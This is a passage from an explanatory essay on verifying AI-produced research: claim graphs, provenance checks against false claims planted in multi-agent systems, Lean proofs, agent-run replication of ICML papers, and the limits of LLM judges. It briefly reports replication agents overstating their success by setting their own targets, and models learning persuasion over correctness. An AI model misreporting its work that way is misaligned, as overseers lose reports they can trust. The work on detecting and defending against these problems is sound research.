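From January 2027, some authors will have to take such an interview before their papers go to full review, according to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). How reliable a failure is as evidence will depend on which authors the journal selects. Suppose the interview fails 80% of authors who don't understand their papers and 20% of those who do, which is about the lowest rate of wrongful failures that 机器之心 reports for the prototype. If a tenth of the authors tested don't understand their papers, they will make up only 31% of those who fail, compared with 80% if half don't. The interview is therefore better suited to papers that already look doubtful. Payan and colleagues advise against treating a failure as proof of misconduct.

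An author who can answer every question about a paper may still have got it wrong. The one author who answered all of Shah's questions had written a paper with a major error in a main conclusion. Shah found the error by reading the paper, and the author then admitted it. With the battery paper, too, an author could explain every choice in the analysis without knowing that the agent had misread a column.

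## Tracing claims to evidence and testing them

Reviewers who only read the battery paper could all miss the misread column, but a new test of the batteries would probably reveal the mistake. A check is inside a population of agents if it consists of another agent's opinion, and outside if its result depends on something the agents do not control, such as a proof checker, an experiment or a later event.

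*Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey of AI systems that do research, ranks checks by whether passing them guarantees that a claim is true and by how hard they are for an agent to pass without being right.

| Rank | Check | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof checker | Mathematics |
| 2 | Running a test | Software |
| 3 | Physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories |
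| 4 | Tracing a claim to a cited source | Literature reviews |
| 5 | Scores from a trained model or other stand-in | Automated research loops |
| 6 | Human expert's judgement | Joint work by people and AI |
| 7 | Agreement among agents, activity logs | Groups of agents |
| 8 | A model's own opinion | LLM judges |

The middle of this ranking is debatable, because a good expert can be a better check than a citation. As the survey acknowledges, a cited source may be real but not support the claim. The top and bottom are easier to defend, and most AI research systems rely on checks near the bottom. Of the 24 systems the survey examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Nine could propose, test and revise ideas without human help. An outside experiment confirmed the results of only one of the nine, a materials-science system called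 CAMEO that predates language-model agents.

### Claim graphs

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and which evidence or earlier claims it rests on. A claim graph stores this record as claims joined by arrows, with each arrow pointing to something the claim relies on. Suppose a reader finds ten texts that all say the additive makes batteries last 12% longer:

| Text | Where it got the figure |
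|---|---|
| 1. Original paper | One laboratory's data |
| 2, 3 and 4. Three reviews | Original paper |
| 5. Survey of battery research | Original paper |
| 6. Press release | Original paper |
| 7. News article | Press release |
| 8. Encyclopedia entry | Survey and news article |
| 9. Investor's report | Encyclopedia entry |
| 10. Chatbot's answer | Encyclopedia entry and investor's report |

To count the sources, the reader follows the arrows from each text until reaching something that relies on no other claim. All ten texts lead to the same data. The chatbot's answer looks well supported because it cites two texts, but the investor's report leads to the encyclopedia entry, and both of the entry's sources lead to the paper.

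Ten independent sources that are each right 80% of the time would multiply the odds of a claim they all support by about a million (4¹⁰), but if all ten were repeating one such source, they would multiply the odds by only 4.

After somebody finds the mistake, a program can also follow the graph's arrows backwards and list every text that relied on the paper. For this, the graph must record whether a claim needs all of its sources or only one. If a second laboratory had measured the same gain and the survey cited both, the survey's claim would still have some support.

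The number of end points is only an upper limit on the number of independent sources, because sources with no arrow between them can still share an error. Two laboratories may use the same faulty instrument, or two models may have learned the same misconception in training. Authors also cite works they did not use and omit works they did.

Agents can record these links as they work, which is easier than reconstructing them later. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites 2025 tests in which leading models succeeded only about 14% of the time at identifying the step where a group of agents went wrong. *What Happens When Science Becomes Faster Than Peer Review?*, by elmerdata, describes a 2026 position paper in which Belinda Mo proposes that research agents automatically save their prompts, model versions, code changes and the links between data and conclusions.

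A finished paper often lacks this information. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that *Into the Unknown* found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers, and that the results show the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

### Stopping a false claim between agents

Xie and colleagues built a provenance system that checks claims while agents are talking. It intercepts each message, splits it into single claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the confirmed ones passes. If a claim contradicts them, the system returns the message to the agent that sent it, along with the conflicting evidence. The system treats all other claims as uncertain.

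The system has three modes for handling uncertain claims. "Speed" forwards them with a warning label, "Balanced" looks up those from influential agents (such as the one that writes the final summary), and "Strict" looks up all of them. The researchers planted false claims in three agent frameworks and compared these modes with a simpler defence, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it.

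| Defence | Final output free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per usable, error-free result | Seconds per usable, error-free result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review themselves | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Developers usually pay by the token, a piece of text that a model reads or writes, so the strictest mode costs about 2.7 times as much as the fastest one. It prevents the error in only five more runs out of a hundred.

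The paper's summary says the system prevents infection in "at least 89% of runs", but 89% is the average for Speed, the weakest mode. In one framework, Speed stopped only 58% of errors presented as company policy. The averages also include plainly worded false claims, which rarely succeeded even without a defence. Without those claims, the average falls to about 86% for Speed and 93% for Strict.

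Blocking false claims was essential. When the system could identify them but not block them, only 3% of final outputs were free of the error, about the same as with no defence (2%).

The system's lookups relied on GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. It would do less well on new findings. No knowledge base contains the additive's true effect, so the 12% figure would remain labelled uncertain. That would still be better than five texts that state the figure as fact. It would be more serious if the system confirmed a false claim by mistake, because it would then reject true claims that contradicted it.

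### Auditable belief updates

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a similar record of each agent's beliefs. It defines a belief as a stored commitment that guides what the agent does, and doesn't claim that models believe things as people do. For each belief, the agent records how strongly it holds the belief, how uncertain it is, the evidence for it, how reliable the source is, and how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation. If a message would change a vulnerable belief a lot but offers little evidence, a filter limits or rejects the change.

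The system tests agreement among other agents separately, multiplying their influence by a number between 0 and 1. The number falls if their sources are not independent, if they have little evidence, if they seem to be coordinating, or if they all belong to one cluster. Forty accounts run by the additive's maker should therefore have almost no influence. This test is close to Goldman's condition, but the proposal's equation doesn't specify how to measure independence or combine the four factors. Measuring independence is the difficult part, especially when an operator is trying to hide the connection.

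In tests on other problems, a prototype of the filter reduced unsafe responses from 68% to 8% across 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless cases. GPT-4o mini judged which responses were unsafe, so this was an internal check. In 400 attacks on agents' tools and memory, the prototype reduced the success rate from 6.5% to zero. These results suggest that the filter can stop some manipulation, but don't show that it can recognise copied agreement.

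Li and colleagues also describe a privacy risk. A system that tracks which of a person's beliefs are easy to change would be useful to anyone who wanted to change those beliefs.

### Formal proof

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, introduced in 2013, is the most popular one among mathematicians. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally verify everything that others have proved.

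Lean accepts a proof only if a small core program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean* that other programs can recheck the proof. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. De Moura gives the example of Alexeev and Mixon, who used ChatGPT to write a Lean proof that settled a problem for which the mathematician Paul Erdős had offered $1,000.

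In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project reported in November, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. For the other 400 or so, readers must follow the argument themselves or rely on someone who has.

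Lean would catch a wrong sign in the middle of a proof, because the next step would no longer follow, but not one in the statement to be proved. For example, Fermat's last theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³. If an agent tries to refute this but leaves out the condition that the numbers must be positive, Lean will accept the solution x = 0, y = 1 and z = 1, which is correct but doesn't refute the theorem.

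*Autonomous Research Agents* points out that the kernel cannot judge whether a formal statement matches the intended one. A person or a model has to do that, so part of the check again depends on judgment within the population. The remaining task is usually much smaller, though, because a reader only has to examine the statement and its definitions. Two agents could also translate the statement separately and use Lean to prove that their versions are equivalent. That would catch a careless omission by one of them, but not a misunderstanding they share.

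Most scientific claims also depend on facts that a proof can't establish. Lean could confirm that the 12% figure follows from the numbers in the column the agent used, but not that the agent chose the right column.

### Replication by agents

Scientists can repeat a study in several ways. In the battery case, running the original code on the same data would repeat the error and give 12% again. Writing a new analysis from the raw data would probably expose the misread column, and testing new batteries would check the claim itself.

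In the summer of 2026, the AI company Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv invited people to reproduce papers from that year's ICML with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants attempted 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge graded their logbooks and found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242.

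The agents found some real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a program that did not optimise the formula given in its paper. Several authors confirmed the findings and began making corrections. Scott's *AI Can Create Faster Than You Can Review* describes an error in the proof of a paper that ICML had selected as a "spotlight". One of the paper's reviewers had admitted not checking all the proofs carefully.

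The 23% figure does not estimate how many ICML papers are wrong, because participants chose which papers to try and some of their claimed falsifications were mistaken. The word "contested" suggests that the 23% includes the 242 papers with conflicting results, which would make up almost half of it.

According to a forum reply to ProCreations, the second-place participant, 405 claims had received conflicting verdicts. One was a mathematical result about values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 in 60 configurations and found that the result failed. Another participant tested four smaller values in three configurations, dismissed a failure at 0.66 as slow convergence, and reported success. The judge accepted both reports because it graded each logbook on its own evidence. If the result does cover 2/3, a single sound counterexample there refutes it, even if it holds for smaller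 values.

One model, GLM-5.2, graded every logbook, so any blind spot it has could affect the whole exercise. The scoring may also have influenced the verdicts. Participants earned two points for verifying or falsifying a claim, one for a small-scale test and none for an inconclusive result. This gave them no reason to favour confirming a paper over refuting it, but it did give them a reason to reach a verdict.

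Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered early participants $20 each in computing credit, which limited what they could test. An audit of the 168 papers that ICML selected for talks put the median cost of a full reproduction at about $8,900, with 17 papers costing over $100,000. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese report on this audit, says that SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, completed 105 reproductions, of which only eight reproduced more than 80% of a paper's claims.

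Many of SAI's attempts failed because files were missing, code would not run, or a paper relied on a public model that had gone offline. After such a failure, outsiders can't check the claim, which is a good reason to trust it less, but the failure does not show that the claim is false.

Agents can also report success too easily. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes twelve attempts to replicate four papers. All twelve passed the completion check and matched all 158 targets the agents recorded. But the attempts differed in how they divided the same paper into targets and in how closely the numbers agreed. An agent that helps define its targets influences how successful it appears, so somebody else should check that the targets cover the paper's main claims.

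### Forecasts and outcomes

Events eventually test a forecast without any agent having to review it. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

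A good scoring rule rewards forecasters for giving their honest probabilities. The logarithmic rule gives 100 × ln(p) points, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Suppose a bot estimates that an event is 70% likely. By that estimate, reporting 70% gives an expected score of −61, while exaggerating to 90% gives −76, because the added penalty if the event doesn't happen outweighs the small gain if it does. The score depends only on the reported probability and the outcome, so a forecast cannot earn points for confident wording, as it could from an LLM judge.

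Outcomes test a forecaster's record better than they test a single forecast. An event with a 30% chance will often happen, so one surprise is little evidence of who was right. Even a long record can mislead if many questions depend on the same event, or if all the bots share a weakness that did not affect their results that season. The results for summer 2026 are strong evidence that the best bots can forecast events a few months ahead about as well as professionals. They are weaker evidence about how well bots forecast events decades away, because nobody can score those forecasts in time to use the results.

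### Audits with a few true labels

For many other claims, an outside check exists but is too expensive to use every time. A common compromise is to have an LLM judge grade every claim and have people or experiments check a random sample. An auditor can then use the sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct its overall result.

In Iversen, Nasri and colleagues' *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, agents compared NeurIPS papers with their published code and reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers. Eleven researchers then checked 120 of these findings and judged two (1.7%) incorrect. With so few errors in the sample, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, but the result still supports taking the agents' reports seriously. The researchers examined only discrepancies the agents had reported, so their check doesn't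 measure how many the agents missed.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if an LLM judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its grades can reduce the number of true labels needed to evaluate the model by more than half. This holds even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

The reason can be seen from a standard formula. Let r be the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. With unlimited free grades and a random sample of true labels, the best simple correction needs

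labels with the judge = (1 − r²) × labels without the judge.

Saving more than half therefore requires r² to exceed 0.5. A judge that makes as many mistakes as the model cannot reach this, because it makes too many mistakes relative to the number it is supposed to find.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and an auditor wants to estimate that accuracy to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Without a judge, the auditor needs about 864 true labels.

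| Judge | Wrong grades | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 864 |
| Finds half of the model's errors, with as many false alarms as misses | 10% | 693 |
| Finds all of the model's errors, with one false alarm for each | 10% | 480 |
| Finds 90% of the model's errors, with as many false alarms as misses | 2% | 181 |

The first two judges are wrong as often as the model and save fewer than half the labels, even though one of them never misses an error. The last judge saves almost 80% because it is much more accurate than the model.

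The limit matters most for the newest models, since there may be no better model to grade them. But it does not apply when the judge's task is easier than the model's, for instance because the judge can run the code or has the answer key. An auditor might also need fewer labels by checking mainly the answers the judge marked wrong. This works well only if the judge misses few errors, and the auditor can't know that without also checking some of the answers the judge marked right.

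Mo proposes applying the same idea to research in general. Automated systems would run routine checks, people would examine random samples and suspicious cases, and claims with serious consequences would get a full review. The random sample is essential because people who see only the cases an AI judge flags won't discover the errors it consistently overlooks.

### Claims without a cheap test

Some claims cannot be settled by any practical experiment, and sometimes nobody can supply the true labels needed for a test sample. Suppose ten agents agree that a tariff made an economic depression worse. Readers can check the dates and trade figures, and a claim graph might show that all ten agents rely on the same two books. But nobody can rerun the decade without the tariff, so historians have to judge what would have happened, and they may disagree even when they accept the same facts.

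Policy research has a similar mixture of testable and untestable claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known types of error AI systems could find in policy evaluations. On a test with one error at a time, the best systems found 99% in July 2026, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier. This progress could make mistakes in published calculations much rarer. But confirming every calculation in a study of a job-training scheme does not show that the scheme would work in another country, or that its benefits justify its cost.

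*Autonomous Research Agents* warns that a strong check on one claim can make a neighbouring claim seem better supported than it is. For example, an experiment may confirm that a chemical reaction occurred while the agent's explanation for it remains untested. Readers can avoid this mistake by asking which check applies to each claim instead of whether the whole paper passed.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an analysis of how AI could improve people's reasoning, considers conceptual research the hardest case. A new distinction may feel clarifying without being correct, and people are bad at telling the difference at the time. If developers train models on what readers find helpful, the models may learn to be persuasive rather than correct. Using other models as judges creates a regress, since small errors in the first judge may grow as later systems learn from it. Forethought recommends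 studying how such errors arise and building tools whose workings outsiders can inspect, but does not claim to solve the problem.

For claims about history or policy, the record of how an agent reached its conclusion still lets a reader see which facts the conclusion depends on, whether the agent considered other interpretations, and how many separate sources it used. But it cannot show how often agents are right when they all agree, because there is no accepted set of right answers to check them against.
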